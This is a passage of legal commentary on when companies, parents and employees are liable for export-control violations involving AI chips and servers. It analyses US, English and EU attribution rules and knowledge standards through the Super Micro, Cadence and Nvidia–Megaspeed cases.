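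Three hypothetical cases illustrate when a company is liable for an employee's crime. A saleswoman who hides a Chinese buyer's identity to meet her quota makes her employer guilty, because the company gets the sale. A warehouse worker who steals ten servers and sells them to a smuggler does not, because the company only loses property. The answer is less clear for a shipping manager who takes a broker's bribe to let a full-price order through. The company has a defence under *Standard Oil* if he cared only about the bribe, but probably not if he also wanted the company to make the sale.

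### Narrower rules in England

English courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime that requires a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will" had committed it. This usually meant the board, the managing director or someone to whom the board had fully delegated its powers. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had run out of the reduced packets, and the shop manager had failed to check. Tesco could escape conviction if the fault lay with "another person" and it had taken proper care itself. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person".

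This rule favours large companies, because they spread decisions across many people. A small firm whose owner signs every contract cannot argue that someone else made the decision. In 2018 the courts threw out the Serious Fraud Office's charges against Barclays over payments to Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. They held that the chief executive and finance director were not the bank's directing mind for the deal, even if they had acted dishonestly, because the board had kept the final say over it.

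Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, an organisation has been guilty of a listed economic crime if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business or deciding how to run it, whatever their job title. Unlike the American rule, the Act does not require any intention to benefit the company. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed extending this liability from economic crimes to all offences.

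### Liability for failing to prevent or supervise

English law also has "failure to prevent" offences, which do not require prosecutors to prove that a senior person was guilty. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who works for it or on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a full defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created similar offences in 2017, for helping others evade tax, and in 2023, for fraud. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations and took effect in September 2025. None of these offences covers breaches of export controls as such, though false paperwork for a shipment might amount to fraud.

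EU Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to make violations of EU sanctions a crime, and gave them until May 2025 to bring it into national law. A company is liable if a person in a "leading position" commits the offence for its benefit, or if a leader's lack of supervision or control made it possible for a subordinate to do so. For trade in banned goods, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 5 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or at least €40 million, and each member state can choose which measure to use. Serious negligence is enough for the offence if the goods have military uses or are on the EU's list of items with both civil and military uses.

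The directive covers EU sanctions, such as those on Russia, and does not enforce American chip controls. A European firm that sent advanced chips to Moscow could face the turnover-based fine. The directive would not apply if the firm sold the chips to a buyer in Shanghai, unless that buyer was under EU sanctions.

### The Super Micro prosecution

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was a senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no court has tried the allegations against the other two.

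According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

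Much of the alleged deception targeted Super Micro's own staff. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance team held shipments and began audits, and Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, because the real servers were already gone. The broadcaster KION reports an allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas. Some of the replicas were reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

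Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that he admitted four counts. Three match the March charges of conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His admission does not establish Liaw's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

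On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. He allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, that Shao is a fugitive, and that Chang is still at large.

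Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro in either indictment. They do not name the company, referring instead to a publicly traded US manufacturer (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). On the day of the new indictment, Super Micro said that it "has never been a target of this investigation" and that Megaspeed was never its customer (Ehsan, 2026, *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*).

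The Justice Department's manual defines a "target" as someone whom prosecutors have substantial evidence against and expect to charge. Someone whose conduct merely falls within the investigation is a "subject", and the company's statement leaves open whether it is one. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro for documents about Liaw and the others came to light in June 2026, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has also demanded records about customers.

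Supermicro blames individuals for the alleged misconduct. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) called the conduct a breach of company policies and controls, and Charles Liang, its chief executive, told investors that the company was a victim. In Taiwan, where a separate investigation led to the detention of four of its employees, the company also said that any misconduct lay with individuals, according to Chen (2026) in *Supermicro: We are cooperating with Taiwan, not under investigation*. Prior (2026) reports in *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people that August.

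An inquiry led by the company's independent directors ended the same month. Supermicro (2026) announced that the inquiry had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the scheme, and that the company had not "directly" sold controlled products to known restricted parties. The words "current" and "directly" matter because Liaw was a member of senior management until March and prosecutors allege indirect sales. The company also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. An earlier inquiry, in 2024, had reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, though Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way.

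### Did the insiders act for the company or against it?

The table applies each rule to what prosecutors allege about Liaw and Chang, assuming they prove all of it. For comparison, it treats the English and European rules as if they covered US export controls.

| Rule | Liaw, co-founder and director | Chang, Taiwan office | Effect of the compliance programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | Company liable | Company liable | No defence, but can influence prosecutors and the sentence |
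| English directing mind | Doubtful | Company not liable | May show that Liaw lacked full authority |
| English senior manager | Company probably liable | Depends on his real role | No defence |
| Failure to prevent | Company liable unless its procedures were reasonable | Same | Full defence if reasonable |
| EU directive | Company liable | Company liable if a leader failed to supervise him | Evidence of supervision |

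Super Micro's best argument under the American rule is that men who tricked its compliance staff were working against the company. But for this purpose, a company's interests differ from its compliance department's. The holds and audits impeded sales, and the company received the money when the sales went through. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had lied "all to drive sales and generate revenues". If that was the motive, the case resembles *Sun-Diamond*, where an executive deceived his employer but was also acting for its benefit. The damage to Super Micro once the scheme became public does not change this, because the test is what the employees intended at the time.

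The argument would be much stronger if trial evidence showed that the brokers had secretly paid Liaw and Chang and that this money was their only motive. Even then, a jury might doubt that a founder was indifferent to his company's sales.

The outcome is less certain under the directing-mind test. Liaw sat on the board, but his colleagues could put his shipments on hold, and he allegedly needed false documents to get them released. Under the reasoning in the Barclays case, this suggests that the board had not given him the final say. This result is odd because a company is less likely to be liable the more elaborately an executive has to deceive it.

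Whether the senior-manager rule applied to Chang would depend on how much of the business he actually ran, which a court would have to determine. Prosecutors call him a general manager in the Taiwan office, while Super Micro calls him a sales manager. In the United States, the company's liability does not depend on his seniority.

Under a failure-to-prevent offence, Super Micro's liability would depend on whether its procedures were good enough. In its favour, the compliance team noticed the growing orders, stopped shipments and sent auditors, and the company says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Against it, sales staff were allegedly able to get holds lifted, and an auditor could accept hospitality from the customer he was checking. The largest burst of diversion that prosecutors describe came after the company had blocked Megaspeed. A jury could reasonably decide either way, and the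 adequacy of its procedures seems the right question to ask about a company in Super Micro's position.

Under the American rule, prosecutors therefore have a plausible case against the company if they can prove their case against Liaw. They can choose whether to bring it, and under Justice Department policy they should consider factors including how widespread the wrongdoing was, the quality of the compliance programme and whether the company cooperated. Super Micro says it is cooperating. Singapore's authorities called its help to them "limited", which the company disputes, according to Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*.

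The company also faces a civil risk. BIS could argue that the servers were unlicensed exports to China, because the regulations treat goods that pass through one country on the way to another as exports to the final destination. Liability would then be strict. Super Micro could answer that its own sale ended in Southeast Asia and that Company-1 made a separate, later export. BIS would then probably have to rely on provisions that require knowledge, and would want to attribute Liaw's knowledge to the company. The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction value, or about $1.02 billion on the $510 million of servers alone. The EU measure, 5 per cent of turnover, would give a similar sum, based on Super Micro's turnover of about $22 billion in the year to June 2025. Under the usual five-year limit, BIS has until spring 2030 to act on those shipments.

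### Should a company answer for a rogue employee?

The argument for holding a company liable even when an employee disobeyed it runs as follows.

1. A company influences how often its employees break the law, through whom it hires, what it pays them for and how closely it checks their work.
2. The company receives the revenue from an unlawful sale, whether or not its managers approved of it.
3. Outsiders often cannot tell an employee who truly went rogue from one whose superiors quietly encouraged the sale.
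4. If disobedience were a defence, a company could therefore issue strict written rules, reward sales regardless and avoid learning how its staff achieved them.
5. The company should therefore answer for an employee's offence even if the employee broke its rules.

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. They fit AI hardware well, because one order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the evidence of who approved it may be in encrypted messages abroad. The first premise is weaker when an employee with no history of misconduct gets around good controls. It is fairly strong for Liaw, who had resigned after an earlier accounting investigation and whom the company took back as a consultant in 2021 and as a board member in December 2023.

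The fairness objection is essentially the one the railroad made in 1909. Criminal punishment expresses blame, and a company that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing blameworthy. The fine also falls on shareholders who could not have stopped the crime, and perhaps on workers who lose their jobs. In the Super Micro case, it would also hurt the compliance staff whom the defendants allegedly deceived. The objection is practical too, because a company that is liable however careful it is has less reason to spend money on precautions.

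Defenders of the rule reply that shareholders have no right to keep the proceeds of an illegal sale, and that prosecutors and judges can treat a careful company leniently. The first point is convincing, but it justifies only taking the money back and perhaps a civil penalty, not a criminal conviction. The second leaves a careful company dependent on leniency that it cannot count on when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

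A failure-to-prevent offence with a reasonable-procedures defence answers most of the objection to corporate liability while preserving most of the case for it. The company would have to prove that its controls were sound, so written rules that nobody enforced would not be enough. Trials would be longer and more technical, and juries might accept an expensive compliance programme as proof of a good one. Economists also argue for penalising both company and employee, based on how each responds to the threat of punishment, but attribution has to be settled first because it determines whether the company can be held liable at all.

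### Parents, successors and foreign companies

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary in the ordinary way. The parent is liable if its own staff took part in the violation or if it used the subsidiary as a sham. It can also be liable if the subsidiary acted as its agent, on its behalf and under its direction, in the transaction at issue.

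If a manager at a US server maker's sales subsidiary in Singapore knowingly sells to a front for a Chinese laboratory, the subsidiary is liable. The parent has a good defence if the subsidiary had already bought the servers and dealt with the customer on its own. But if a vice-president at the parent in California approved the order knowing who the buyer was, the parent has committed its own violation. Applied Materials also took part directly, because it shipped the partly assembled machines to its Korean subsidiary.

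When two companies merge, the surviving company normally inherits the other's liabilities, including penalties for past export violations. A buyer that acquires only a company's assets usually does not take on its liabilities, but courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the deal was in substance a merger, if the new company merely continues the old one, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape liability.

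In 2002 an administrative law judge allowed BIS to pursue the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich over unlicensed exports of biological toxins by a business whose assets it had bought. The judge accepted that a buyer can be liable if it continues substantially the same business, and Sigma-Aldrich settled for $1.76 million. Without a rule like this, the owners of a chip reseller under investigation could sell its stock, staff and customer list to a new company, leaving BIS to fine a company with little left. The rule also gives honest buyers a reason to check a target's past sales before buying it.

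Respondeat superior also applies to foreign companies, as it did to Ionia, the Greek shipping company. American export law covers these companies through their products. A server that a Taiwanese firm builds in Taiwan can be subject to the EAR if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. It can also be covered under BIS's foreign direct product rules if a factory made its chips with certain American technology or equipment. If the firm's sales manager in Taipei knowingly sends such servers to China without a licence, the firm can be prosecuted even though neither the goods nor the manager ever entered the United States.

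Collecting the penalty is harder. Until 2016, federal rules required prosecutors to send a summons to a company's last known address or main place of business in the United States, so a foreign firm with no American office could argue that nobody had properly served it. An amendment that year let prosecutors serve companies abroad. A court still cannot arrest a company, and a foreign firm with no American assets can ignore the case. Doing so would seriously hurt most large chipmakers and server makers, because they depend on American customers, banks or technology. A small trading firm in Hong Kong that exists to move a few shipments has much less reason to appear.

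## What a company must know to be liable

The law treats an employee's knowledge as the company's, but export offences differ in how much the employee has to know. Some require no knowledge. For others, BIS must show that someone at the company knew the goods were going somewhere forbidden, or was aware of a high probability that they were. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that someone knew the sale was unlawful.

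### From honest mistake to wilful crime

Suppose a California reseller without a licence ships $10 million of servers to a Singapore trading company that is secretly an alias of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List. The reseller's liability depends on its sales manager's state of mind.

| Mental state | What the sales manager knew | What the reseller faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | Checked the buyer and found nothing wrong | A civil penalty of up to $20 million, though the base in a settlement would probably be at most $10 million |
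| Knowledge, including "reason to know" | Saw that the buyer's staff used the laboratory's email addresses, and thought it was probably the laboratory | The same civil maximum, but more possible charges and a greater risk that BIS calls the case egregious |
| Deliberate ignorance | Suspected the same, and told staff not to look into the buyer | As above, and prosecutors can use the ignorance to prove knowledge of the facts |
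| Wilfulness | Knew that the buyer was the laboratory and that the sale was illegal | Criminal fines and forfeiture as well as civil penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for the manager |

The civil maximum is the same in every row, but proof of knowledge makes a finding of egregiousness more likely and lets BIS charge companies whose own part in the deal needed no licence. The EAR prohibit anyone from selling, financing, transporting or servicing goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with them. A repair firm that maintains servers it knows were smuggled therefore commits its own violation.

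Knowledge under the EAR concerns facts, such as who the customer is, while wilfulness concerns the law. Seagate knew that it was selling to Huawei but believed the rules did not cover its drives, so it had knowledge without wilfulness. A defendant can act wilfully without knowing which regulation applies. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold guns without a federal licence, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the licensing rule. He had promised to file off the serial numbers, which was good evidence that he knew he was breaking some law. Swapping the labels on a crate of servers would be similar evidence against a manager.

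### High probability and warning signs

The EAR's definition of knowledge covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* adds that the agency may infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The definition gives no percentage, so a company cannot tell exactly when suspicion becomes knowledge.

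The EAR treat "reason to know" as another name for the same standard, so a person must have been aware of the high probability, and carelessness alone is not enough. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, which covers someone who overlooks an obvious clue. BIS blurred this difference in the Cadence order by also relying on "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". That wording is looser because an employee can notice something odd about a customer without concluding that the customer is probably a front. Cadence settled, so no court tested the wording in that case.

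BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or "red flags", that it expects exporters to recognise. The older, general ones include a customer that is reluctant to say what a product is for, turns down routine installation and training, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. In May 2025 the agency added signs specific to AI chips, such as a buyer that cannot show that its data centre has the power and cooling to run them. Under BIS's general guidance, a seller may rely on what a customer tells it unless it sees a warning sign. In that case it must investigate, and if doubt remains it should hold the sale or ask BIS.

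A buyer's signed statement that it is not a front rarely removes a seller's doubt. Suppose the seller puts the chance that the buyer is a front at 60 per cent. If all honest buyers would sign and 95 per cent of fronts would too, the signature lowers that chance only to about 59 per cent. An independent check, such as a site visit or a search of the company register, is stronger evidence because a front is much less likely to pass it.

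### Deliberate ignorance

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court ruled that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court found that a Hong Kong manufacturer met both conditions. The manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, using a model bought outside the United States that carried no American patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that it had copied the design.

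Deliberate ignorance differs from awareness of a high probability because the person also takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact. A sales director who thinks a customer is probably a front and ships anyway already has knowledge under the Export Administration Regulations. If the director also forbids staff to ask where the servers will go, that is deliberate ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters not to "self-blind" in this way.

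The extra step makes little difference to civil liability, because the director already knew enough to be liable, but it can matter a good deal in a criminal trial. Courts commonly allow juries to treat deliberate ignorance of a fact as knowledge of it. Prosecutors must still prove that the director knew the sale was unlawful, though an order not to ask questions is useful evidence of that too.

### Knowledge scattered among employees

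In a large company, each employee may know only part of what is happening. For example, an engineer at a server maker may know that a customer's machines are on a university's campus, and a compliance officer may know that the university is on the Entity List, but neither knows both facts. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can combine these facts and treat the company as knowing that it is supplying a listed university.

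The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer in Boston handed a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide work into small parts, and that a company should not escape liability just because nobody had put the parts together.

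The offence also required wilfulness, which the judge did not let the jury establish in the same way. The jury had to find either that an individual employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to file. The second option comes close to treating the company as having its own state of mind, but it still requires evidence of an attitude, not just a collection of facts.

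In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (SAIC, 2010), a different appeals court was more sceptical of collective knowledge. SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing slightly radioactive materials while it had business ties that the government considered conflicts of interest. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for payment. The judge told the jury it could rely on the employees' collective knowledge, and the jury found against SAIC. The appeals court set aside the verdict on those claims because the instruction allowed the jury to combine innocent information held by people who may never have spoken to each other. Carlson cites both cases for the rule that a court may infer a company's knowledge of facts, but not its intent, by combining what its employees know.

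Courts have good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. The engineer's fact and the compliance officer's fact together describe an unlawful sale. But intent is a choice, and convicting the company of a wilful crime in this example would condemn it for a choice that no one made. A civil penalty for failing to connect the facts is easier to justify, because the company decides how its departments share information and would otherwise gain by keeping them from sharing it.

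### Cadence and its customer's two names

The 2025 case against Cadence Design Systems involved strict liability, reason to know and wilfulness. The company's Shanghai subsidiary, Cadence China, had been selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) since 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission leads.

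BIS added the university to the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American parts in the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would need licences. Over the next five years, Cadence China made 56 unlicensed sales and loans of hardware, software and chip designs to CSCC, worth about $45.3 million.

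Several sales staff knew who the customer was. Three months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 an account executive told a professor at the university that future projects could go through CSCC or under any other name. In March 2016 a regional sales director who worked on the CSCC account gave a presentation that listed the university as embargoed. In 2019 another sales manager had a weekly email recalled and resent without its mention of the People's Liberation Army. The account executive had a strong motive to keep the business, since commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the executive's pay in 2020.

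The BIS order describes what other departments knew about CSCC's links to the university. Technicians installed hardware on the university's campus, and one of them called the site a "military based campus". Cadence's records listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the campus. In 2016 a vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region told a senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, the project that had put the university on the list. Cadence China sold CSCC more than $43 million of goods after that exchange.

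The finance staff became suspicious for a different reason. CSCC paid late, and in April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice-president suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead. The staff treated the lack of information about CSCC as a credit problem, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

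Until 2019 one export control officer ran the compliance programme for all of Cadence. The officer had trained the China sales team to report customers with military links or suspicious addresses, but depended on them to do so. As Carlson notes, nobody has alleged that the officer knew the facts about CSCC. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user was involved, but the letter added almost nothing because CSCC was hiding its own identity.

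A 2020 rule change led Cadence to review its Chinese customers for military links. Its legal team found the university's email addresses and the campus installations in the company's own records, and Cadence dropped CSCC that September. Cadence could have found much of this years earlier by searching its customer database for the university's name.

Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe. The head of CSCC had written to a Cadence executive that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium. A deputy general counsel wrote that "we also know they are related with respect to all these transactions". An engineering director explained that he would have to move Phytium's contacts from the CSCC account, where many were still listed. Cadence again obtained written assurances and also confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity with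 verifiable addresses. These steps did not make the transfer lawful, because Cadence already knew that the goods had reached the university unlawfully, and the EAR forbid transferring goods with that knowledge. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium at the end of March 2021, about a week before BIS listed Phytium too.

### The guilty plea and the civil settlement

In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls, admitting that it had acted wilfully through its subsidiary. The parties agreed to treat the full $45.3 million value of the goods as the "gross gain", which set the maximum fine at about $90.6 million. Other prosecutors will probably cite this agreement to argue that gain means revenue. The fine was about $72.5 million, after a 20 per cent reduction for cooperating and improving its compliance, and Cadence forfeited another $45.3 million.

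Cadence agreed to pay just over $140.6 million in total, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). The civil penalty was $95 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The criminal and civil sums add up to about $213 million, but Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* explains that the Departments of Justice and Commerce coordinated them to reduce the net amount.

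The two departments described the same sales differently. Prosecutors had to show that Cadence acted wilfully, so the plea relies on employees who knew that CSCC was the university and that selling to it was illegal. BIS brought 61 charges and alleged only "reason to know" in 58 of them. It alleged no knowledge in the other three, which concern software that Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron went on downloading after BIS listed them. Gaps in Cadence's systems had allowed the downloads. Cadence had procedures to prevent them, and most were unusable without licence keys that the companies never received, but they were still violations because liability was strict.

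BIS may have chosen the lower standard partly to show that the agency was willing to apply it. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* links the settlement to complaints from members of Congress in late 2024 that BIS had not used its full definition of knowledge.

Carlson presents Cadence as an example of collective knowledge, in which sales, technical, finance, legal, engineering and materials staff each knew part of the facts. BIS built its civil case this way, but the guilty plea did not depend on collective knowledge. The regional sales director knew that the university was off limits and dealt with its staff on the CSCC account, so at least one person knew both essential facts. Cadence is therefore weak evidence that a company can be convicted when its employees each know only part of the facts.

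The Justice Department charged no employees alongside the company. Cadence dismissed one sales manager in 2021 and the account executive in 2024, and the regional sales director left in 2021. The plea agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution, but the three worked in China, where American prosecutors would have great difficulty bringing them to court.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Cadence China met its customer and installed the goods on site, but many sellers of AI hardware are much further from the final user. Nvidia's chips generally go through server makers to reach data-centre operators such as Megaspeed, the Singapore company named in the Super Micro indictment of December 2026. Nvidia's sale to a server maker in a permitted country may have needed no licence, so BIS or prosecutors would have to prove that Nvidia knew where the chips were going next.

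A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside certain boxes during a site visit. He said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed in July 2025, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026). *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates a halt in sales to October. The dates matter because a company is judged on what it knew when it made each sale.

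Nvidia's executives also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Tim Teter, the general counsel, testified that he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he found out "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The disagreement matters less for the company than for Huang. Under the American rule, Nvidia is treated as knowing what Teter learned in the course of his job, whether or not he passed it on. Huang's knowledge would bear on his own liability and, in a civil case, on how seriously BIS viewed the company's conduct.

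There is little public evidence that Nvidia knew of any diversion before May 2025. A seller can learn from a request for records that investigators are interested in a customer, but not what they have found. Knowing that Megaspeed rented computing to Chinese firms would also have proved little, since renting was generally lawful until November 2026. The refusal to open the boxes was a much clearer warning sign. If it prompted the listing, as Huang testified, Nvidia responded as BIS's guidance recommends.

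Nvidia would find any later sales harder to defend. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cut-off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If Nvidia sold chips to a server maker while aware that they would probably go to Megaspeed, the "no sell" listing would be strong evidence that it had seen the risk. The imports do not prove that Nvidia made such a sale, because a server maker could have used chips it already had, or a reseller could have hidden the buyer's name.

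Huang's defence is that diversion happens too far down the supply chain for Nvidia to control. He testified that it probably came from leakage by Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic). He conceded that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

A chip designer can be almost certain that some of its sales will end in diversion without being aware of a high probability of diversion in any particular sale. Suppose it makes 200 sales, each with a 2 per cent chance of diversion. It can be about 98 per cent sure that at least one will be diverted, and should expect about four. But the EAR are most naturally read as requiring awareness of a high probability in a particular sale, which the designer does not have. The position changes once there is a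 warning sign about a particular buyer.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to a "customer" that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This statement is narrower than the legal test, which is awareness of a high probability, because a company can have that awareness without settling on a belief. The word "customer" may also leave out companies that bought through a server maker. Huang also states that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. If that was true of everyone at Nvidia who dealt with the account, it would be a good answer to a charge based on knowledge.

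Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia, and the December indictment does not accuse the company or Huang of direct involvement. In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Sellers can no longer claim they had no warning about Megaspeed, although a buyer could still deceive them by using a new front company.

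### Should sellers have to investigate their customers?

If a seller were liable only when it actually knew of a violation, checking a customer could only hurt the seller. A reseller expecting to make $2 million on an order could spend $50,000 on an investigation and learn that it had to turn the order down, while a competitor that asked no questions would keep the profit. Treating awareness of a high probability of a violation as knowledge removes much of this advantage, because a seller that can see warning signs can't escape liability by refusing to confirm them.

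The high-probability standard still leaves a gap, because a seller that never looks may never see a warning sign. Nvidia discovered that some boxes at Megaspeed were off limits only because it visited, and a supplier that had not visited would not have had that warning sign to explain. This is the best argument for a positive duty to investigate before a sale. BIS's long-standing guidance imposes no general duty to investigate when there are no warning signs, but its November 2026 rule goes further by requiring "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, foundries and data centres.

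Some in Congress want chip designers to do more about diversion. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee asked Nvidia's audit committee whether it agreed that the diversion of billions of dollars of products was a material risk. The letter argued that controls "are undermined when corporations ignore the diversion of prohibited exports".

Critics answer that a duty to investigate makes sellers guarantee the conduct of strangers. A chip designer cannot search a warehouse in Singapore or demand a stranger's bank records. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The government's record partly supports him, since it inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not put the company on the Entity List for another 17 months. Sellers that fear liability may also refuse honest buyers in Malaysia or Singapore because refusing is cheaper than checking. The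 cost of checks would burden small resellers more than Nvidia.

The objection is strong against strict liability, under which a seller can do everything reasonable and still owe a penalty. It is weaker against the high-probability standard, which does not hold an honestly deceived seller liable. A duty to investigate could fall anywhere between them, depending on how much checking it demands. Requiring Nvidia to trace every chip through three resales would come close to making it guarantee where its chips end up. Requiring it to ask server makers who is buying large orders, and to stop supplying an order when the buyer refuses an inspection, would cost far less and would have been useful in the Megaspeed case.

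## When employees, executives and owners are personally liable

An employee who knowingly helps to smuggle chips commits a crime even if the employer ordered the sale and kept all the money. An executive who failed to notice the smuggling is much harder to punish, because American export law has no crime of failing to supervise. In the AI chip cases since 2025, prosecutors have mostly charged people who owned or ran small companies.

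### Ways of taking part in a violation

ECRA covers the exporter and anyone who causes, helps with or conspires in a violation, or lies to the government about an export. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that each defendant acted wilfully.

Suppose a broker in Kuala Lumpur orders servers from a reseller in California, says they are for a Malaysian university and sends them on to Shenzhen. The broker has caused an unlicensed export to China and can be liable for it, even though the broker exported nothing from the United States and the reseller believed the story. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes an innocent person to do a prohibited act as having done it directly. The lie about the university may be a separate violation, because the EAR's ban on false statements to the government covers those made through someone else, such as a reseller filling in an export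 declaration.

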